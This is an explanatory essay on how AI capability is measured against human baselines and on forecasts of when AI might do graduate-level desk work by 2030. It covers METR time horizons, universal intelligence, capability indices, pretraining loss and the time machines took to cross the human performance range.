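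### How agents do at real work

Companies have begun to publish results from work that their own staff hand to AI agents. The best source so far is OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which is mainly about how much agents speed up AI research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded 79% of the time at checking on models during training, but failed 75% of the time at complex programming for running models.

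If agents complete slightly less than half of tasks in the two-to-four-hour range, their horizon on this work is probably around two or three hours. That is about a tenth of METR's 27 hours, though the models may have been different.

The gap is wider at higher reliability. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimates METR-style horizons from another index of AI ability and compares them with company data for the same models. At 80% success, the METR-style horizon is 33 times as long as the one from OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as the one from Google's. The gap at OpenAI also grew between June and October 2026. Naam concludes that forecasts based on METR's chart are badly misleading about real work.

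Naam discusses a weakness in the comparison, which is that some real tasks may be impossible. Employees sometimes ask for things that can't be done, or explain them so badly that nobody could do them. If this were true of more than a fifth of the tasks at every length, no system or person could have an 80% success rate at any length. To find out how far agents fall short of employees, somebody would have to give employees a sample of the same requests and count their failures too.

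Epoch AI came closer to a direct comparison by giving six models real tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, although the six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two that score highest on its index of abilities. Research at Epoch AI is probably harder than an ordinary desk job, so this doesn't prove that the models would fail at one. It does show that a model can score very well on the index and still fall short of an employer's standard.

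### How the faults move the date

We can express a fault in the measurement as extra doublings, and so as a delay. The table starts from 27 hours in November 2026 and gives the date when agents would reach 167 hours.

| Assumption | Extra doublings | Date if doubling takes 3.6 months | Date if doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's figures are right, and success half the time is enough | 0 | September 2027 | June 2028 |
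| True horizons are 2.3 times shorter | 1.2 | January 2028 | February 2029 |
| Agents must succeed 80% of the time (β = 1) | 2 | April 2028 | August 2029 |
| Agents must succeed 80% of the time (β = 0.6) | 3.3 | September 2028 | May 2030 |
| Horizons are 100 times shorter in the field concerned | 6.6 | September 2029 | April 2032 |

Errors in the human completion times matter least. Even an error by a factor of 2.3 shifts the forecast by only four to eight months. Reliability matters more, especially if the agent's success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, because it then still makes many mistakes on short tasks.

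The last row matters most for the claim about 2030, because that claim covers 50 different desk jobs. METR has found similar exponential trends outside software but very different horizons, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several powers of ten. Because abilities are uneven, a single system could have a horizon of 27 hours at programming and 16 minutes at something else, and an average of the two would describe neither. The claim requires acceptable work in all 50 jobs, so the relevant horizon is the one for the job the system does worst, which nobody has measured.

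### Counting how often people fail

METR's time horizon uses a 50% success rate for tasks of every length. This is unfair to machines if people also fail more often at long tasks. If only 40% of skilled people can finish a certain 30-hour task, an agent that finishes it half the time is already better at it than they are, but it only just meets METR's threshold.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* therefore proposes comparing agents with people's success rate at each task length. By that measure, AI would reach human-level horizons in roughly 2026 or 2027. In principle, this method suits the claim about 2030 better, because that claim also compares success rates. It is met if AI produces acceptable work at least as often as graduates do.

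One way to measure an agent's time horizon is to find the task length at which its success curve crosses the human one. The result depends heavily on how hard the people tried, and METR has played down its figures for human success because the people it hired had little incentive to finish the long tasks. If the two curves are nearly parallel, a slight change in either can move the crossing point enormously. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* gives an extreme example in its title, a horizon of more than 800,000 years. It also recalculates the horizon for Opus 4.5 on the assumption that well-motivated people would do about twice as well on the longest tasks, and the horizon falls to 35.9 minutes.

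Even a large change in the horizon moves the estimated date only from early to late 2026, and this is the defence of the estimate. But by late 2026 Epoch AI was still finding that the best models fell short of its employees' standard. An estimate that barely depends on one assumption can still be wrong because of others, such as the choice of tidy software tasks.

### Scales based on the world's population

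Time is a poor unit for many abilities. Somebody who can't follow a logical argument won't necessarily follow it after another ten hours. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, instead measure how difficult a question is by the share of people who can answer it. The level of a question is

*L* = −log_B(*p*),

where *p* is the share of the world's population that would succeed and B is the base of the logarithm. In base 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and a question that one in a hundred can answer is at level 2. At level 5 it would be one in 100,000, or about 80,000 people alive today.

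How a machine compares with people depends on which people are chosen. Suppose that 35% of a group of students can solve a certain problem, but only 5% of the world's population can. The problem's level is −log₁₀(0.35) = 0.46 for the students and −log₁₀(0.05) = 1.30 for the world. An AI system that can just manage this problem beats 65% of the students and 95% of the world's population, and a headline could give either figure as the share of humans it beats.

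Most tests of AI come with results for students, colleagues or people who do paid tasks online, and nobody has given the tests to a representative sample of humanity. Romero and colleagues try to fill the gap with language models. They start from tests with published human results, including PISA, the international survey of 15-year-olds' schoolwork, and UK Biobank, a large British health study. For each question, they give a language model

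- the question and its answer;
- a description of the people who took the test, such as their ages and countries;
- the share of them who succeeded;
- a description of the world's population.

The researchers then ask the model to estimate what share of the world's population would succeed. The estimate has to allow for people who had little schooling, for what adults forget after leaving school, and for illness and decline in old age.

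Romero and colleagues checked the method by using part of a test's sample to predict the results of the whole sample. The best version made small errors and mostly put the questions in the right order of difficulty. This is useful evidence that a language model can adjust for differences between groups of test-takers, such as younger and older people. It is weaker evidence that a model can do this for the whole world's population, because no sample includes people who have never taken such a test. The published results may also have been in the model's training data, in which case it would do better in this check than on a new test.

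Using a language model to build the scale for measuring language models is somewhat circular. If the model overestimates how many people can do the tasks that language models do easily, the scale will place those tasks at too low a level. A few surveys in countries that international tests usually leave out would show how serious the problem is.

Romero and colleagues also fit a different base for each of 18 kinds of ability and knowledge, so that a step on one scale means the same as a step on another. On these scales, compared with people, current AI came out further ahead in knowledge than in other abilities. This fits the common experience of a chatbot that knows a lot about tax law but loses track of a simple instruction. The separate scales also describe uneven abilities better than a single score does, because they measure the unevenness in human terms.

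The claim about 2030 calls for a comparison with graduates, not with the world's population. If 60% of graduates can do a task, its level among graduates is only 0.22, however rare the skill is worldwide. The method allows this comparison because the reference group is described in the text given to the language model and can be changed there. Someone judging the claim could ask the model about graduates with a year's office experience, then check its answers by testing a few hundred such graduates.

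### Common faults in human baselines

A human baseline is the measured performance of a specified group of people on the same tasks as the AI. Romero and colleagues cite a 2025 review of such baselines in which Wei and colleagues repeatedly found the same faults: small samples, participants chosen because they were easiest to recruit, different sets of questions for people and machines, and no indication of how uncertain the human result was.

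Leaving out the uncertainty is a serious problem. If three people out of five solve a problem, the success rate is 60%, but the true rate in the population could easily be anywhere from 15% to 95%. An AI system that scores 70% on that problem could be far above people or far below them. METR typically has about four attempts at each task, which is too few for a reliable figure on any one task, but it can still get a fairly steady trend by combining hundreds of them.

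Convenience samples can skew a result in either direction. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, experts in the subject get about 70% right, and models were already scoring 85–88% when Romero and colleagues wrote. The same models would have looked even better against non-experts, and might have looked ordinary against prize-winning professors. Any of these comparisons is honest if the people are identified, but headlines about "human" performance seldom include that information.

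### Percentiles for ten abilities

In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a protocol that would avoid most of these faults. They propose testing ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing what one knows), executive functions such as planning, problem solving, and social cognition. Each faculty would be tested with several tasks in different formats, all unseen by developers and checked by an independent organisation.

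A large sample of adults does the same tasks as the AI system under the same conditions. The sample should match the population in age, sex and other demographic traits, except that everyone in it has at least finished secondary school. The AI system's result is a profile showing the percentage of these people it outperforms in each of ten faculties. The ten results need not be added together, so a weakness in memory, for example, stays visible.

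Burnell and colleagues suggest that a system above the median in all ten faculties would probably do well in many real situations. Most adults would not meet that standard, including most who are good at their jobs. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all ten (0.5¹⁰). Abilities tend to go together, so the real share would be larger, but still well under half.

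Percentiles also barely distinguish between systems at the top. A system slightly better than almost everyone and one a thousand times better can both be at the 99th percentile. A logarithmic scale such as Romero's separates these cases more clearly, at least until no human can do the task.

The profiles in the DeepMind paper describe imaginary systems. Researchers still lack good tests for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition, and Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown how a weakness in one faculty affects performance at work. They recommend testing a system on the actual job before using it there. Until researchers have run both cognitive tests and tests on the job with the same systems, a full profile would be a useful guide to what might go wrong in an office, but it would not measure how much of the work a system can do.

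### The same model with different software

Even with perfect human baselines, the result of a comparison depends on what counts as the machine. A model normally runs inside other software, which lets it use tools, save notes and try again after a mistake. In ARC-AGI-3, a successor to Chollet's grid puzzles, the player has to work out the rules of small, unfamiliar games. The same model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% on it with one set of software and 99.9% with another.

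Readers who saw only one of the scores might conclude that Astra had trouble learning new rules or that the problem was solved, depending on which score they saw. Which score to use for the claim about 2030 depends on whether the software would also help in an office. If it is a general way to keep notes and test ideas, the company can sell it with the model, and the higher score is the fair one. If programmers designed it around these particular games, the higher score partly reflects their intelligence, and an employer with an unusual filing system can't expect them to write new software for it.

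The effect is sometimes smaller. When METR moved its tests to new software, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon on the same tasks fell from 289 minutes to 270, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. Both changes are within measurement uncertainty. But GPT-4o and o3 seemed to do better with the old software, so METR could not assume that one set-up suits every model.

Burnell and colleagues think researchers should test the whole system, because companies often don't reveal how the parts fit together and customers never use the model alone. They compare measuring a machine's intelligence this way to saying that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator, so they propose giving people the same tools. If the machine can use the internet, a test of historical knowledge becomes a test of searching, but people and machines at least take the same test. Giving people the same tools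 is clearly right for desk work, since hardly anybody does accounts without a computer.

### When the machine wins at every price

Skilled people's scores can't serve as a pass mark once machines beat all of them. Kinniment and colleagues found that, on most of METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models already match or beat the people it tested. METR (2026) reviews possible measures and considers which would still work if models did this on every task.

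The review starts with two curves that show how good a result an agent and a person can each achieve on a given budget. At present, agents tend to do better on small budgets and people on large ones, because agents make quick progress and then get stuck. METR calls the budget at which the curves cross the expenditure horizon. If it is $500, the agent is the better choice below that amount and the person above it. The horizon rises as agents improve. If an agent does better at every budget, the curves no longer cross and the horizon is undefined.

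A ratio of costs stays useful for longer. If a person charges $2,000 to reach a certain standard and an agent reaches it for $40, the agent is 50 times cheaper, and the ratio is still meaningful if it rises to 500. But it can only be calculated if a person can reach that standard at some price. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem has no human cost to compare with, because mathematicians had worked on the problem for generations without solving it.

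## Measuring machines without people

Human scores cannot show how far a machine has surpassed all people, and most human baselines come from small, unrepresentative groups. A measure that did not refer to people would avoid both problems. One candidate is a mathematical definition of intelligence. Others rank AI systems against one another, record how well they predict text, or track economic output. These measures can show that machines are improving, and sometimes how fast, but forecasters also need to know which score marks the milestone before they can predict when machines will reach it.

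### A formula for universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a definition that would apply equally to humans, dogs, flies and chatbots. They took existing informal definitions, condensed them into the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned that phrase into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

- π is the agent, which can be anything that receives information and acts on it.
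- μ is an environment, such as a maze or a game, that answers each action with an observation and a reward. The sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment.
- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence.

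Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count the most. Legg and Hutter defend this by pointing to intelligence tests, where the accepted answer after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. They want agents to do better on average if they prefer simpler explanations. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to simplicity. The weighting is a problem for forecasters because the tasks employers pay for may not be the ones with short programs.

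Two environments show how the sum works. In the first, Legg and Hutter's playground slide, an agent at the bottom can rest for a tiny reward or climb for none, and after climbing it slides down for a much larger reward. All the rewards halve with each turn. An agent that always rests earns 1/16 in total, while one that alternates between climbing and sliding earns 1/3. In the second, a bench, resting earns 1/2 on the first turn, 1/4 on the second and so on, and climbing earns nothing. There the agent that always rests earns 1, and the one that climbs every other turn earns 1/3.

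Suppose the shortest program for the bench is 3 bits long and the one for the slide is 5 bits long. Their weights are then 1/8 and 1/32.

| Agent | Bench | Slide | Total (bench 3 bits, slide 5 bits) | Total (bench 5 bits, slide 3 bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always rests | 1 | 1/16 | 0.127 | 0.039 |
| Climbs every other turn | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.052 | 0.052 |

Nobody can do the full calculation, partly because there are infinitely many environments and partly because there is no general way to calculate K. To be certain of K, you would have to rule out every shorter program that might describe the same environment. Some of these run for a very long time, and there is no general way to tell which will ever stop. Researchers can keep finding shorter programs, but they can't always prove that they have found the shortest.

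### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program also depends on the computer that runs it, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. The last column of the table shows that the agents can swap places in the ranking, with no change in their behavior, if a different machine makes the slide simpler to describe than the bench.

The choice of computer matters more in Legg and Hutter's formula than in many other uses of program length. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other with a translation program, so switching computers changes every length by at most a fixed number of bits. Somebody compressing a large file can ignore an extra 20 bits, but in the formula 20 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

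Legg and Hutter acknowledged that rankings could change with the machine, but expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents and simple machines. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that the effect can be large. In one of their environments, the first action leads either to the highest possible reward for ever or to none at all. On a machine that gives this environment a weight of 0.999, an agent scores above 0.999 if it happens to start with the right action and below 0.001 if it doesn't. Any agent that a computer can run, even one that does nothing, scores close to the top on some machine. AIXI, a theoretical agent designed to get the highest possible score, scores close to the bottom on another. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) repeats the warning that a bad choice of machine can stop AIXI from ever learning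 to act well.

Nobody would choose such a contrived machine by accident, and Leike and Hutter call their own examples unnatural. However, no one has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. One could require that the machine be easy to imitate on some standard computer, but then someone has to choose that computer. Choosing a reference machine therefore means deciding how much each task counts, which Majumdar argues every definition of AGI has to do. Legg and Hutter avoid choosing tasks by their value to people, but they have to choose a reference machine instead, which is harder to justify.

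Goldfeder and colleagues object that no system with finite resources could do well in every computable environment. That would be a problem for universal intelligence as a goal, but a scale can be useful even if no system reaches the top of it.

Practical versions exist. Legg and Veness (2011, *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*) replaced the infinite sum with a random sample of programs in a very simple language. They tried this on a handful of learning algorithms, and the more sophisticated ones generally scored higher. José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe designed the Anytime Universal Intelligence Test, which, according to the AGI Society, generates interactive environments and can test agents of very different speeds and abilities.

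In 2011 Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues gave a simplified test of this kind to people and to Q-learning, a textbook algorithm that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards. The two did about equally well. Legg and Hutter had suspected that something like this might happen, because much of the human brain is specialised for information from human senses. Q-learning was nowhere near being able to do a person's job, so the human score would have been useless to a forecaster as a threshold.

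### Scales built from models alone

Other researchers let AI systems' own results define the scale. Epoch AI's index of abilities, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines scores from dozens of benchmarks into one number for each model. It uses item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare candidates who have answered different questions. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

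score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*s*(*A* − *D*))),

where *A* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *s* is how sharply scores rise with ability. Epoch AI estimates all of these together, by looking for the values that best reproduce the known results.

Suppose *s* is 1, and an old model scores 50% on an easy benchmark and 12% on a hard one. A score of 50% means that the model's ability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and 12% means that the difficulty is about two units above the ability. If a new model scores 50% on the hard benchmark, it must be about two units more able than the old model, and it should score about 88% on the easy benchmark, on which it has not been tested. The index can therefore compare models released years apart, even when the older benchmarks are too easy to be worth running on the newer models.

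Epoch AI calculates its index without using any human scores. But people chose the benchmarks, mostly because they cared about mathematics, programming and science, so the index measures progress in those subjects. The index also has no natural zero. Adding ten to every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged, so Epoch AI has to fix the scale by convention.

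The trend has become steeper since 2024, though at different times for different companies. According to *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of notes begun in 2024, the best score at any given time rose about twice as fast after OpenAI introduced reasoning models in the second half of 2024. Scores for Anthropic's models didn't speed up until late 2025, when they also began to rise about twice as fast. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) examines METR's graph of Anthropic's version of the index, which has a trend of about 29 points a year.

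Many people have attributed the second acceleration to AI agents helping to develop AI. Nostalgebraist suggests instead that Anthropic may have made the same switch as OpenAI, a year or so later. If agents are speeding up their own development, the slope may well keep rising, but if each company gets only one such jump, the present slope is a better guess for the next three years.

### How well a model predicts text

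Developers also use a measure that needs no benchmark, called pretraining loss or log-perplexity. During pretraining, the stage that uses most of the text, a model learns to predict the next token, and the loss measures how badly it does this on text it hasn't seen. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". You give the model the first three words and look up the probability it gave to "chocolate". You do the same for every token in a large sample, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results.

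A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69. At 40% the loss would be 0.92, and at 100% it would be zero. No real model can get to zero, because even a perfect predictor can't know whether somebody will write "chocolate" or "cheese" next.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that the simple process of learning to predict text produces most of the intelligence in modern AI, and that other techniques mainly harness it. In November 2026 he published OpenAI's figures for its models' prediction losses and proposed that developers use this measure to agree on limits. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 started to produce groundbreaking mathematics. OpenAI expects further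 "transformative capabilities" at 0.68 to 0.70.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, covers 13 models tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast.

There are several reasons to be careful with that figure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a worry that the graph may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens. A model that divides the same code into fewer, longer tokens has to predict more text with each one, so its loss per token can rise even if it predicts the code equally well. The philosopher Toby Ord has also suggested that the shape of the curve could be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that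 OpenAI admits the sample of unseen text is small.

Even if the drop is real, it may not continue. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then got the delayed gains all at once. OpenAI described the model released around March 2026, just as the curve bends, as the result of two years of research. On this view, the slow and fast periods are each misleading on their own, and a forecaster should average them.

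The date when loss reaches OpenAI's window of 0.68 to 0.70 depends heavily on the rate chosen. This calculation starts from a loss of 0.76 in November 2026.

| Rate | Fall in loss per year | Date for 0.70 | Date for 0.68 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since February 2026 | 0.156 | April 2027 | May 2027 |
| Average since GPT-4 in 2023 | 0.042 | April 2028 | October 2028 |
| From 2022 to early 2026 | 0.022 | August 2029 | July 2030 |

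### What loss leaves out

After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, rewarding a model for solving problems, and it learns among other things to reason before it answers. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's reply to Pachocki, Kaplan (2026) points out that pretraining loss doesn't measure anything the model learns at this later stage. Lorica (2026) gives GPT-4o and o3 as an example in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. The figures below, from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), show loss alongside Anthropic's version of the capability index.

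| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 is 22 points more capable. GPT-4.5 is 12 points less capable than o3, even though its loss is lower by the equivalent of more than a year of progress at the old rate. Someone who tracked only loss between 2023 and 2025 would have concluded that AI was barely improving, since GPT-5.2 predicted text little better than GPT-4.

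In 2026 the two measures disagreed in the opposite direction. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports on a METR research note about why loss shows a sharp break when Epoch AI's index doesn't. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how well they use extra output, such as longer reasoning. Kaplan still considers loss an excellent research tool, because it can predict how strong a model will be after pretraining. But the index is the safer guide for the claim about 2030, because employers would be using the finished product.

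Companies can also change a loss figure without changing what a model can do. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the extreme example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Its loss would be infinite, because it would give every Z a probability of zero and the negative logarithm of zero is infinite. Each company also currently measures loss on its own code, so figures from different companies can't be compared directly.

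### Turning loss into a date

In 2023 Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI proposed the direct approach, a way to derive a requirement for human-level work from a model's loss. In their setup, a judge reads a text one token at a time and has to decide whether a person or a model wrote it. If the model predicted human writing perfectly, the judge could not tell its writing from a person's, however long the text. If a system can write a whole research paper that no judge can tell from a scientist's, it can presumably do the scientist's work, or at least the part that appears in the paper.

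The amount of text the judge needs depends on the model's excess loss, which is its loss minus the lowest loss that any predictor could achieve. For a perfect judge who starts with no opinion,

tokens needed ≈ ln(odds the judge wants) ÷ excess loss.

With an excess loss of 0.1 and odds of 9 to 1, the judge needs 2.2 ÷ 0.1 = 22 tokens, or about a sentence. For the judge to need a 10,000-token paper, the model's excess loss has to fall to 0.00022, about 450 times lower. The scaling law that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022 implies that excess loss falls by about 30% for each tenfold increase in training compute. If that rate holds, the model needs 17 tenfold increases.

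Human judges are much worse than a perfect judge, so Barnett and Besiroglu include a factor for how much more text a human needs. If the factor is 50, an excess loss of 0.011 is low enough, and the model needs only six tenfold increases in effective compute. The assumption about the judge therefore changes the compute requirement by a factor of about 10¹¹, a difference of more than ten years even if effective compute keeps growing by a factor of 10.7 a year.

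The direct approach leaves the brain out of its calculation but still uses human work as the target. People also wrote the text the model learns to predict, and the length of a human project determines how long the model must go undetected.

Barnett and Besiroglu present the result as an upper limit, because a system could do a job well without being able to pass for the person who used to do it. That is sensible, but the limit's accuracy depends on the estimate of the lowest possible loss. In the example, an error of 0.01 in that estimate is nearly as large as the excess loss the model has to reach. According to Larsen and colleagues, Pachocki acknowledges four problems with using loss to set limits, including that the lowest possible loss is unknown. The scaling law also describes general internet text, which a model could predict almost perfectly while still making mistakes in the rare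 passages where a scientist has a new idea.

### Economic output

Economic statistics measure what AI does for its users and require no test of a machine or a person. World output has grown by roughly 3% a year in recent decades, which doubles it in about 23 years. Growth of 30% a year would double it in less than three years. A forecaster could define the arrival of transformative AI as the first year of such growth, without having to decide whether the machines responsible were intelligent.

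However, output growth can stay low long after machines become very capable. Suppose that people spend half their working hours on tasks that AI learns to do at no cost, and that every product still needs the other half. Once everyone has moved to the remaining tasks, output per worker has doubled and can't rise further without other improvements. If the change takes ten years, it adds about 7 percentage points to annual growth, which leaves growth far below the 30% threshold even though machines do half of the work people used to do.

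Businesses also take time to reorganise. The first commercial power stations opened in the early 1880s, but electric motors didn't supply half the power in American factories until around 1920. AI may spread faster, since customers can use it over the internet, but output would still be slow to show whether a claim with a deadline of 1 January 2030 had come true.

The statistics also depend partly on human comparisons. If AI cuts the price of tax advice from $300 to $3 and the same people buy it, spending on tax advice falls by 99%. Statisticians can count this as a fall in price, with output unchanged, only if they decide that the AI's advice is as good as an accountant's.

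### Where the threshold comes from

At 29 points a year, the capability index would rise by about 90 points between December 2026 and the claim's deadline, roughly four times the gap between GPT-4o and o3. This increase can't be turned into a probability for the claim until someone specifies which score corresponds to an ordinary educated adult.

One could give people the same benchmarks and place them on the scale as if they were another model, but a single number for ability works only if systems that do better on one benchmark tend to do better on the others. This is largely true of language models, but people have a different pattern of strengths. An office manager might score close to zero on graduate-level physics, far below current AI, and still handle a dispute between two suppliers better than any model, so the manager's place on the scale would depend on which task was used. Nguyen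 and Fithian's curve for converting the time a task takes people into its difficulty for AI is a better way to relate people to the scale, but it covers only METR's tasks, which are mostly software.

A threshold can also come from an effect in the world. Anyone who has watched a pot boil once can mark the boiling point on a thermometer and predict when the next pot will boil, even if the thermometer's scale makes no reference to water. OpenAI did something similar when it noted the loss at which its models began to produce important mathematics. No human score was involved, although the results were important because mathematicians had failed to solve the problems.

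The method works less well for something that hasn't happened yet. OpenAI's window of 0.68 to 0.70 is a guess about abilities that no model had shown at higher losses, and such guesses have a poor record. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

Forecasters do better when an effect grows gradually, because they can measure its early stages. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) asks how much extra research labour a given rise in Epoch AI's index provides. Recently a moderate rise has provided a lot, and Davidson thinks AI labour has already about doubled the pace of progress. Someone concerned about self-improving AI could extrapolate from that relationship to the point where research no longer needs people, or to a tenfold speed-up, without having to decide whether the system was as intelligent as a human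 researcher.

Thresholds for transformative AI and many specific dangers can be based on effects, without reference to human ability. But the claim about 2030 uses graduates' work as its threshold, so no improvement in the scale can remove the need for comparison with graduates. Judges could still use the scale to reduce the amount of human testing. They could record the index score at which a system first meets the standard in each of the 50 desk jobs, and use the scores from the first jobs to reach it to estimate how far away the others are.

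Nobody has collected those scores yet. If the hardest job needs 60 points more than the best systems have in December 2026, AI systems would reach that score around the beginning of 2029 on the present trend, or in early 2031 if it needs 120 points more.

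## Forecasting past the human level

The brain proves that human-level intelligence is possible, but we know of no creature more intelligent than people in general, so a forecast of AI far beyond people has to rest on other evidence. The claim about 2030 only requires AI to do an ordinary adult's work, but this evidence still matters to it, because AI that speeds up AI research could make that happen sooner.

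### Whether the human range is narrow

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on the blog Overcoming Bias that the village idiot and Einstein are almost at the same point on a scale of intelligence that also includes mice and chimpanzees, because all human brains have nearly the same design. In daily life, the two seem to be at opposite ends of the scale. Nick Bostrom used a similar diagram in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. If Yudkowsky and Bostrom are right, AI that improves steadily will take a long time to match the least able person but will pass the most able one soon after.

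*How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?* argues that the width of the range of human intelligence determines how long the world would have between AI that can change the economy and AI that could threaten humanity's survival.

The diagram has no units, however, and the width of the human range depends on which units we choose. A commenter on Overcoming Bias suggested the "sentience quotient", which rates a brain by how fast it processes information for its weight. It puts everyone from the village idiot to Einstein at about 13, while a superintelligence could reach 50. Another commenter objected that processing information is not the same as intelligence. Brains differ very little in speed per kilogram, so this scale was bound to make the human range look tiny. A single line also represents uneven abilities poorly. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* points out that it puts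 narrow AI below people, even though such systems outperform people at some tasks.

*Making or breaking a thinking machine*, from AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace, argues that similar brains need not mean a narrow range of intelligence. According to Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), Grace's own explanation for the range is mutational load. On this view, people share one design, but each brain has its own collection of small genetic faults. Similarly, a car with a misfiring engine may be only half as fast as a car of the same design in perfect order. You can't tell from their shared design how much work an engineer starting from scratch would need to get from the slower speed to the faster one.

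### How long machines took to cross it

AI Impacts also collected records of how long machines took to go from the level of a human beginner to that of the best players. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020) has the most detailed figures. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, and Korzekwa (2020), on the video game StarCraft, cover games with patchier records.

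| Task | From | To | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Above the best human rating, 2006 | 49 |
| Go | Beginner, before 1987 | Above the best player, 2017 | More than 30 |
| Draughts | Beginner | Above the best player | More than 30 |
| StarCraft | Beginner, 1998 | Strong professional, 2018 | About 20 |
| Labelling photographs | Untrained person | Trained person | 3 |

The first complete chess program had a rating of about 800, typical of a beginner. In 2006 a program called Rybka reached 2902, higher than any person has ever been rated, after an average gain of about 43 points a year. By July 2020 the best program had a rating of 3558, a further gain of about 47 points a year. Chess programs thus improved gradually through the human range and kept about the same pace beyond it. The rating of 800 is uncertain because it comes from a diagram without a source, but an error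 of a few hundred points would not change this conclusion.

This is good evidence that the human level is not a natural stopping point, and some evidence that the range of human ability is not very narrow. But most of the tasks are games, and years are a poor measure of the range's width because the resources behind AI now grow much faster. If the computing available to chess programs doubled every two years, it grew about 24-million-fold between 1957 and 2006. Effective compute has recently grown 10.7-fold a year, and at that rate the same increase would take just over seven years. If better programming contributed as much to chess as faster hardware did, matching the combined gain would take about 14 years.

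### Mathematics

Machines crossed the human range in mathematics far more quickly. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI reported that their best system solved just over half of a set of problems that a bright middle-school pupil should always get right. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind achieved gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school-age mathematicians.

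In autumn 2026, models solved problems that professional mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Three of these solutions have versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

- The local smoothing conjecture, from 1991, concerns how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's models proved it on 18 October and the proof was in Lean a day later, according to the company's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026).
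- VP ≠ VNP is an algebraic relative of the famous P ≠ NP problem and had been open since the late 1970s. Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs on 23 November, as Scott Aaronson recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026).
- The polynomial Hirsch conjecture held that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a many-dimensional solid. OpenAI's AI-generated disproof came out a day later. Sophie Huiberts describes it in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (November 2026).

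AI therefore took about five years to cross the human range in mathematics, compared with 49 in chess. Effective compute grows about 140,000-fold in five years at a rate of 10.7 times a year, so the range looks narrower than in chess even allowing for faster growth in resources. This fits Yudkowsky's prediction well.

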